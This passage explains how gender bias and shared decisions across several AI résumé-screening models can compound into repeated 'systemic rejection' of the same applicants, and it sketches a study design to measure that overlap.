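In the first row, women are about one and a half times as likely as men to be rejected every time (0.698⁶ compared with 0.65⁶). In the second, every model is just as biased, but women who are rejected in one place are more likely to succeed in another, so the difference between women and men almost vanishes. Biases of equal size therefore do more harm when they are in the same direction.

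The last row assumes that all six models make the same decision about each person, in which case 65 percent of men and 69.8 percent of women would be rejected by every employer, however often they apply. Shared decisions would make rejection much harder to escape even without gender bias. Real models would fall between the extremes, since any sensible screen should reject the least qualified applicants.

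All five models that An and colleagues compared slightly favored women over men for entry-level jobs. But these average gaps don't show whether the models reject the same individuals. Two models that each reject 65 of the same 100 applicants must both reject at least 30 of them and could reject the same 65. If their decisions were unrelated, they would have about 42 rejections in common.

The pymetrics study provides evidence from actual hiring. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses the term "systemic rejection" for the repeated rejection of the same person. However, the pymetrics study covers only one vendor's assessments, so it can't show whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are trained separately, would reject the same applicants.

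To test this, researchers would need to give several models the same résumés and compare the number that all of them reject with the number expected from each model's rejection rate. The résumés would have to be of similar quality, because agreement about unqualified applicants is no cause for concern. For gender bias, researchers could start with the pairs in which changing the name changes the answer. GPT-3.5 had about 2,600 of these in the yes-or-no test. If other models changed their answers on the same pairs, a woman rejected by one model because of her name would probably be rejected by the others too.
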